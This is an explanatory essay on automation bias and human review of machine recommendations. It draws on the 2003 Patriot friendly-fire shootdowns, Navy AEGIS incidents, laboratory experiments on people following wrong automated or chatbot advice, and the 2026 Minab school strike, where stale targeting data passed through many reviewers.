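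It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and her co-authors write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target. Hawley, however, attributes both shootdowns to the decision to rely on the automatic mode. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, the Tornado's crew died even though a person had to approve the shot.

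### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries began keeping their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 over central Iraq, back towards the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first launcher to become ready would fire. It fired a PAC-3, a missile that steers itself towards its target at the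 end of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the PAC-3 hit White's aircraft.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. Its investigators concluded that operators had mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery reported the supposed missile to the command centre, which designated it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and judged itself to be the target. This agreement left all three crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, although the published summary did not say how.

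According to Central Command, people decided to fire because they believed something false, while Hawley says the director did not decide to fire. Both may describe the same order, since Hawley says that telling the batteries to bring their launchers to ready was "tantamount to an order to engage". His account explains more, including why the operators saw a missile, which Central Command's summary left unexplained. But it is one expert's reconstruction, published 14 years after the event.

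If Hawley is right, the standby procedure failed even though it worked as commanders had designed it. It stopped the system from firing until a person acted, but that person did not know his action was the last one needed, so he gave his approval without making the decision.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley argued that this was unfair because the board judged the director in hindsight and the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

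### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no attacking missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

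In about 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, which sounds like an excellent record. The error rate per engagement was nevertheless high because there were so few real missiles. If *m* is the number of enemy missiles engaged, *n* the number of friendly flights and *f* the chance that a flight ends in a mistaken engagement, then

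share of engagements that are mistaken = *nf* / (*m* + *nf*)

With 9 missiles, 41,000 flights and *f* at 1 in 20,500, 2 of 11 engagements were mistaken, or 18 per cent. If Patriot had engaged 500 Iraqi missiles, the same faults would have produced 2 mistaken engagements out of 502, or 0.4 per cent. To bring the share down to 1 per cent with the actual 9 missiles, *f* would have had to fall to about 1 in 450,000, which is 22 times lower.

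The calculation treats each flight as a single chance of error, but several batteries might have tracked the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units, including those of allies, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could kill someone. It described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that crews had learned to trust the software. Both would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, when nearly every alarm is real and a delay lets a warhead through. But these crews faced many friendly aircraft and very few missiles, so an alarm was much weaker evidence of an attack.

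The type of alarm also mattered. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles. The only time a US crew fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, the target was the Tornado. Patriot's reputation rested on its use against Scuds, which fly very differently from an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado case alone can't establish an error rate, but it gives crews a reason not to extend their trust in one kind of classification to another.

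Patriot systems also raised false alarms outside the two fatal cases. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS report about Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery. The battery's operators saw "spurious targets" marked as ballistic missiles, sometimes where nothing existed, and wondered whether they were real. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that on 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 in preparation for firing. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at the battery.

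### How much automation explains

The investigations ranked the causes differently. For the Tornado, Central Command stressed the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Defense Science Board put the poor performance of the encrypted IFF mode first, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a weakness seen in many training exercises. It ranked second the lack of a common picture of the sky among Patriot, airborne radar planes and Navy ships. It ranked Patriot's automatic protocol and the related training third.

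These rankings can be reconciled, because correcting any one of several faults could have saved the Tornado. The RAF board concluded that a working transponder would have prevented the engagement, but it also thought that a short delay probably would have. Assigning automation a percentage of the blame therefore makes little sense. But transponders do break, and one reason to have people in the control station is to notice when a broken one has caused the software to make a mistake. Although the failed transponder explains the software's error, it doesn't explain why two trained people accepted the result.

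Hawley studied that second question for the Army. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory why operators had trusted the machine so much. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigators' documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. The team traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

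Hawley begins with the designers, who automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. They paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and warnings about it did not reach the people who wrote the training courses. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and drilled them in fixed routines. The conditions for automation bias were in place before the first launch of the war, and crews accepted the software's recommendation without looking for evidence against it.

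The explanation is unusual because it treats deference as something the Army taught. Psychologists often describe automation bias as a habit that people slip into, and experiments have measured it in volunteers. But the Army, whose culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", had also instructed Patriot crews to defer. A soldier who held fire would have gone against his training while what looked like a missile headed for his own position.

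This leads Hawley to his best-known conclusion, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He adds that developers and users claimed to meet the requirement for "positive human control" even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. His conclusion fits the Tornado shootdown, where the crew's decision matched the software's and rested on the same missing signal. Testing it more generally would require knowing how often crews rejected false alarms, but the published figures count only the shots they took. The operators in Riggs's account evidently doubted some of what they saw. "De facto fully automated" therefore describes the two fatal decisions well, but nobody has measured how well it describes crews' other decisions.

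Hawley also has a stake in the argument. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army against relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and he says a member of the investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. The warning supports his argument because he made it before the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board, whose members were mostly retired officers and engineers, independently recommended more operator control and training with confusing scenarios.

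### The Navy's alternative

The US Navy has a similar system on its warships, called AEGIS. Both systems can classify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare the two function by function and find that they differ mainly in how each service uses them. The Army preferred the automatic mode in 2003, while the Navy's staffing, doctrine and training favour human decisions. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track on an AEGIS ship, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

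The Navy also taught its crews to expect faults. A training manual from 1991 warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that gives no reply. A Patriot crew with that training would have had a reason to doubt that the Tornado's silence meant it was hostile. But the manual also says that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy, which is the same answer the Army's software gave.

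This comparison is good evidence that an organisation can choose how much its people defer to a machine, since two services made different choices with nearly the same technology. It is weaker evidence about which choice is safer, because a warship has more people available than a van, and Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion.

The Navy's approach had already failed in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. According to Kahn and her co-authors, later analysis found that AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a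 military aircraft that was descending.

Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted wrong information from a machine, the *Vincennes* crew failed to take in correct information. Kahn and colleagues describe the *Vincennes* case as a bias against automation. Hawley groups it with the problems that led to the Patriot shootdowns, because in both cases operators of a complex system failed to understand the situation under pressure. His grouping makes sense if the *Vincennes* crew misread its displays, since misreading a display does not necessarily mean distrusting it.

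A crew that disagrees with the software more often will not necessarily make fewer mistakes. Suppose the software classifies 1,000 tracks and gets 20 wrong. A sceptical crew that corrects 15 of those errors but wrongly changes 30 correct classifications ends up with 35 errors instead of 20. Independent judgment helps only if the crew has evidence besides the software's output and is calm and skilled enough to use it.

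In a more recent AEGIS mistake, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some systemic, and mentions the added stress of a volley of drones and missiles that arrived earlier than the crew expected.

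### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled air operations, first responded to White's death by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that authorisation, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign, and by luck there were no incoming missiles for it to stop. The Air Force still had authority over Patriot launches when Hawley wrote in 2017.

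The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. It replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby and made clear which action would cause a launch. That would address the confusion that Hawley believes led to White's death, but it would do much less to stop a crew like the one that fired at the Tornado, because that crew believed the symbol on its screen and would presumably have consented.

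The Army also planned a larger command cell, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser, to make firing decisions in place of the two people in the van. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. These measures address the crews' missing information and habit of deference more directly than a consent button does.

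The Army tested new software and the command cell in 2006. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reports that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were "all-too-frequent". Crews had attended their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test could not fairly show how well skilled operators would perform under the new arrangement. The formal request to release the software mostly left these problems out. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, concluded that Patriot had become so complex that it needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

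In a demonstration project, Hawley's team tried a different kind of training, in which expert instructors led crews through difficult cases and deliberate practice. He reports positive results. Units gained access to the extra equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise its courses around the method. It also kept moving soldiers to other posts before they became proficient, which Hawley says takes several years.

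In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. He credited the Army with one important change, which was accepting that the system could be wrong. Even a long period without real shootdowns would be hard to attribute to better crews while the Air Force had the final say over launches. Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because operators who had to approve every shot could not keep up with a large missile attack. He would have crews learn from experience when to trust it, but his later observations suggest that most did not stay in the job long enough to do so.

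## Experiments on people who check machine advice

Unlike the Patriot records, experiments can measure how often people accept a machine's mistakes, because the experimenters plant the errors and know every correct answer. Psychologists have run such tests since the 1990s, at first with simulated cockpits and more recently with chatbots.

### Following bad advice and overlooking what the machine missed

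Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. A caseworker who stops a family's benefits because of a false fraud alert also makes this kind of error. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a caseworker misses an obvious underpayment because the software raised no alert.

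Much of the early evidence comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people with and without a computer aid on a simulated flight task. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight sessions of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges, and they pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

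The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). The correct information was on the same screen as the wrong instructions, but students followed an average of 3.92 of the six (65 per cent), and only one student followed none of them.

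The students underestimated the aid, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain this. On average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling afterwards, so it may have resulted from how they had worked.

The aid still improved overall performance. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right than the other group on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If those rates held for any mix of events, the aid would lower overall performance only if it mishandled more than about one event in five. An organisation that looks at total accuracy would keep the aid, and would be right to if all errors were equally serious.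 But students with the aid did much worse on the events it mishandled, and those are the cases a reviewer is there to catch.

### Why people miss rare errors

In the flight experiment, the aid mishandled about one event in eight. Many real systems fail far less often, and people are bad at finding things that rarely occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied this with a task modelled on baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

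Experts show the same pattern as the volunteers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a later account from Wolfe's laboratory (which puts the lower rate in the original experiment at 2 per cent), describes a test with radiologists who screen for breast cancer. They read 100 cases in the laboratory, half of them with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also added the same cases to a hospital's normal workload over many months. In ordinary screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30 per cent of the added cancers in the hospital, more than double their rate in the laboratory. A busy clinic differs from a laboratory in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

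People seem to see rare targets as well as common ones but demand more evidence before reporting them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the amount of evidence people required by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that researchers have left weak results unpublished.

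A calculation shows why even a sensible reviewer would behave like this. Suppose each case gives off some amount of suspicious evidence, which varies around 0 for harmless cases and around 3 for bad ones, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If *p* is the share of cases that are bad, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should stop a case when the evidence exceeds

threshold = 1.5 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / 3

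When half of the cases are bad, the threshold is 1.5 and the reviewer misses 7 per cent of them. When 1 per cent are bad, the threshold rises to about 3.03 and the reviewer, with the same eyesight and skill, misses 51 per cent. In 10,000 cases with 100 bad ones, the higher threshold catches 49 bad cases and stops 12 harmless ones. The lower threshold would catch 93 bad cases but also stop about 660 harmless ones. The lower threshold makes sense only if letting a bad case through is at least 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

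A more accurate machine can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. If the volunteers' miss rates applied to machine errors, a machine that was wrong in half of 10,000 cases would make 5,000 errors, and reviewers would miss 350 of them. A machine that was wrong in 1 per cent of cases would make 100 errors, and reviewers would miss 30. The more accurate machine is still preferable because fewer errors get through, but its reviewers would catch 70 per cent of its errors instead of 93 per cent. Those reviewers would also be poorly prepared if errors suddenly became common, for example after a faulty software update.

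A rare kind of error may be even harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of about 200 million trials from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players gave low priority to the particular items they hardly ever saw. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, compares this to mammography, where cancer may be present in 1 per cent of cases but any one sign of it can be ten times rarer.

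These searchers had no machine advising them, so applying the results to reviewers assumes that people behave similarly when they check machine advice. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift, by 0.97 on the same scale, when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but most reviewers never get such prompt feedback. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, they widen their idea of what counts as a target as targets become rarer. A reviewer who never hears how cases turned out might therefore flag more doubtful cases over time. The radiologists, however, still missed more with only occasional feedback, and they are the closest comparison for real reviewers because they were doing their normal job.

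### People with a wrong AI assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, reports three experiments on "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave tested how people deal with a chatbot that is often wrong. Participants solved seven problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

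In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT inside the survey as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, always confidently and with a short justification. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they adopted correct answers 93 per cent of the time and wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than those who worked alone (77 against 65 out of 100), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

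The figure of 80 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and those who worked alone got more than half of the problems wrong, so some participants who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. A better measure is the fall in accuracy, from 46 per cent correct without AI to 32 per cent when the AI was wrong. Participants were free to ignore the chatbot's advice, and they consulted it on only 53 per cent of those problems. If it had no effect when they left it closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when they opened it, which is still a large effect.

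The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. Roughly half had 30 seconds for each problem and the others had no limit. The limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent on one problem that everyone worked on without AI, and from 52 to 39 per cent when the chatbot was available. Shaw and Nave counted a problem as wrong if time ran out before the person answered, which may explain part of the fall.

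But the limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. Those who opened the chat adopted its wrong answers 72 per cent of the time under the limit and 75 per cent without it. They adopted its correct answers 67 per cent of the time under the limit and 80 per cent without it, and the difference between the two patterns was not statistically significant. Too little time can still be enough to make a review fail, as the workloads in Gaza and at Cigna suggest. But the experiment suggests that people with all the time they want may not use it to check, so an institution that gives its reviewers half an hour per case may still get little checking.

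The third experiment had 450 online participants. About half earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often (92 against 88 per cent), so they had not simply become more suspicious of it. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly in the two experiments for which Shaw and Nave give comparable figures.

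| Group | Without AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Rewards and feedback improved accuracy in every column, but they did not remove the harm from wrong advice. With wrong AI advice, accuracy was 19 points lower than without AI in the rewarded group and 12 points lower in the other group. Part of the improvement therefore came from people trying harder at the puzzles in general. The same participants received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

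The result may not carry over to accurate systems. This chatbot was wrong half the time, so participants quickly learned from feedback that its answers needed checking. If a system erred only once in 100 cases, feedback would show reviewers that agreeing was right in the other 99. The findings on rare targets suggest that this could make people less watchful.

In both experiments, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to resist wrong answers in the first experiment but not in the second. An institution that chooses reviewers who are enthusiastic about the software may therefore get weaker checks, though no experiment here tested selecting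 reviewers that way.

Regular use could also weaken the skill that checking requires. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research on physicians who used AI during endoscopies, which reported that repeatedly deferring to the software can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it. If that holds elsewhere, a reviewer who could catch errors when the system was new may be less able to do so a few years later.

### Attempts to make people check

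The flight simulator also provided an early test of remedies. Skitka reports a second experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

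Only the training about errors reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training and 3.31 after being told that they must verify. That is a third fewer than with normal training, but still 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. No kind of training reduced omission errors, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeat in the published version. People who are told that the machine's instructions may be wrong can check each one when it appears, but the warning helps less when no instruction appears, because they would have to keep watching everything.

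Neither the prompt to verify nor the presence of a second person had a significant effect on either kind of error. However, the second student, the "co-pilot", had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as help monitor the screen, while the "pilot" pressed all the buttons. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a busy colleague to notice the machine's errors, but weaker evidence against using someone whose only job is to notice them.

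Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful people. Either way, a rule that names someone as responsible doesn't necessarily make that person feel responsible.

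When they described their decisions afterwards, the same pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing information that had never been on their displays. This is a problem for rules that require reviewers to record their reasons, because a pilot who sincerely misremembers checking an instrument could write a convincing account of the check. The finding is a reason not to treat such records as proof of checking. It is not a reason to stop requiring them, since the experiment did not test whether writing reasons down improves decisions.

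Designers have also tried to change the moment at which a person accepts advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) mentions explanations and "cognitive forcing functions", interface features meant to make people think before they rely on a recommendation. One such feature would require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers indirect evidence on this approach. In the group without rewards, people who opened the chat at most once did better than frequent users on problems where the AI was wrong, solving 42 per cent against 27 per cent, but worse where it was right, solving 48 per cent against 77 per cent. Participants chose for themselves how to work, so the comparison can't show what would happen if an institution made everyone judge first.

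In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot justified each wrong answer, and most people who asked for its help still accepted the answer. No group received answers without a justification, so the effect of the justification is unknown.

Attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly failed. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his colleagues report trying seven changes, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only a burst of trials with common targets and feedback improved detection, and it also caused more false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list other failures. Showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at did not help. Filming people as they searched made them better at finding targets in general but did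 not narrow the gap between rare and common ones. Results for two searchers are inconsistent across studies.

In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned more money than common ones. When reward favoured one target and frequency favoured another, frequency had the stronger effect.

In another experiment, described by Becker and colleagues, people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of saying whether one was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared. But this method flags an item in every picture, even when there is no target, so other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was a target. The effect then came back. By analogy, reviewers who had to name the weakest point in every file might still approve the file without proper scrutiny at the next step.

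Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10 per cent of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback, in which targets were common or always present, improved detection in the ordinary trials (partial η² = 0.25, a large effect by psychology's conventions). False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

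When students had to look for both T and O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted trials. Eye tracking showed that they directed their gaze towards items resembling the more frequent letter, without inspecting more items overall. If reviewers respond the same way, an officer whose planted cases all contain mistaken identities would get better at finding those but not much better at noticing an arrest without legal grounds. Planted cases may also add little where there are already two reviewers. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each image.

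### Participants with little to lose

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, who risked only giving a wrong answer or losing $0.20. The pilots and radiologists were doing skilled work they knew well, but the pilots flew simulated aircraft. No participant had a commander demanding more targets or expected to lose a job for disagreeing with the software. The experiments also gave participants unusually good evidence. The students in the flight simulator, for example, knew that their gauges were never wrong, a certainty the Patriot crews did not have.

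All of these experiments measured how well people catch a machine's errors, and none tested whether people refuse unlawful orders. The low-prevalence effect could plausibly apply to refusal too, since an unlawful order may be one file among thousands of routine ones, and a reviewer has to notice it before refusing it. Training people to spot the machine's mistakes would help less with such orders, because the machine has not made a mistake in these cases.

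The effect of incentives is harder to predict. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected bad advice twice as often when they were paid for accuracy and could see their mistakes. An official who is promoted for clearing files quickly, and must explain every rejection of the machine's advice to an irritated superior, has the opposite incentive. Such officials might reject bad advice much less often than participants in these experiments did, even when they could see exactly what was wrong.

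## Many reviewers relying on the same evidence: the Minab school strike of 2026

An institution can try to guard against careless reviewers by adding more of them. The US military does this with bombing targets, which analysts, lawyers and commanders review before anyone fires. None of them stopped the strike on a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran. US Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Iranian health officials put the dead at more than 165, ProPublica reports.

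The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by mid-October 2026, so most of what is known about the military's decisions comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters. Some of them worked on the investigation, but outsiders can't check their accounts against the report, and any of them may have wanted to shift blame to another office.

### How a school stayed on a target list

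The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that builders fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015. By 2016, the watchtowers were gone and the site had three public entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

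The American database entry still listed a military facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the database, which planners use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as a 1980s system that relies heavily on manual updates. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

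In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and logged them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the targeting database. According to The Decoder, staff also reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The analyst had detected the error seven years before the strike but had no working veto, because logging the changes did not affect whether the building remained a target.

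The imagery used for the strike was also seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, its age can't fully explain the mistake, because commercial satellite images already showed the football pitch in 2018. The military's imagery may have been less clear, or the people using it may have had no reason to look for a school.

In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs. Maven also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, according to Air Force Times, and it includes Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Minab site went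 into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about 42 an hour. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

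These figures are evidence of haste, but they don't show how long anyone spent checking the school. The "several minutes" refers to preparing lists, which includes judging how well the targets fit the operation's aims. The 24 hours refers to the attack, whose targets staff had chosen beforehand. For Lavender, by contrast, an officer said how many seconds he spent on each person.

### The checks between the list and the launch

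A proposed target goes through a series of steps that the military calls the "kill chain". These steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who prepare targets for attack), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review.

Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades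 of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Until 2025, teams working to reduce civilian harm would probably also have looked at the site. The Biden administration built up these teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether civilians are present and develop less dangerous ways to strike. Their review was never mandatory, but officials said it had become routine.

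Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the civilian-harm teams, cutting their staff by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Officials involved in the investigation said no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. They blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning and operations.

If a basic check of whether a building still matches its description takes five minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 83 hours. Before the cut at Centcom, ten people could have finished in a little over eight hours, while the one person left would need a week of 12-hour days. But the larger team would have caught nothing if planners had not shown it the list, so restoring the staff would be only part of a remedy.

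One former Pentagon official called the strike a natural result of the Trump administration's changes, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the officials who described the investigation could not say whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about Minab. The reason to think they would have is that the school operated openly. A recent picture of the site might have been enough to raise doubts, whereas finding out who was using a phone in Gaza could take serious intelligence work.

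Commanders had the final decision. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to Common Dreams' summary of that report, the officers received messages saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". A later CNN article by Zachary Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats two sources' explanation that the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. Those sources said that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

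According to Common Dreams, the messages were about the intelligence behind the target list and did not single out the school. A commander can easily set aside a warning like that because it doesn't show which entries are wrong, and acting on it means checking or postponing many targets. Old data may also have seemed normal, since some of the target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

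### Six reviewers and one record

Suppose six reviewers examine a bad target and each misses the problem with probability 0.7. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so together they stop about 88 per cent of bad targets.

Now suppose all six rely on the same record, and the record is wrong for 70 per cent of bad targets. Each reviewer still misses 70 per cent, but they all miss the same ones, so the group misses 70 per cent too. The second to sixth reviewers catch no additional bad targets, even if they are conscientious.

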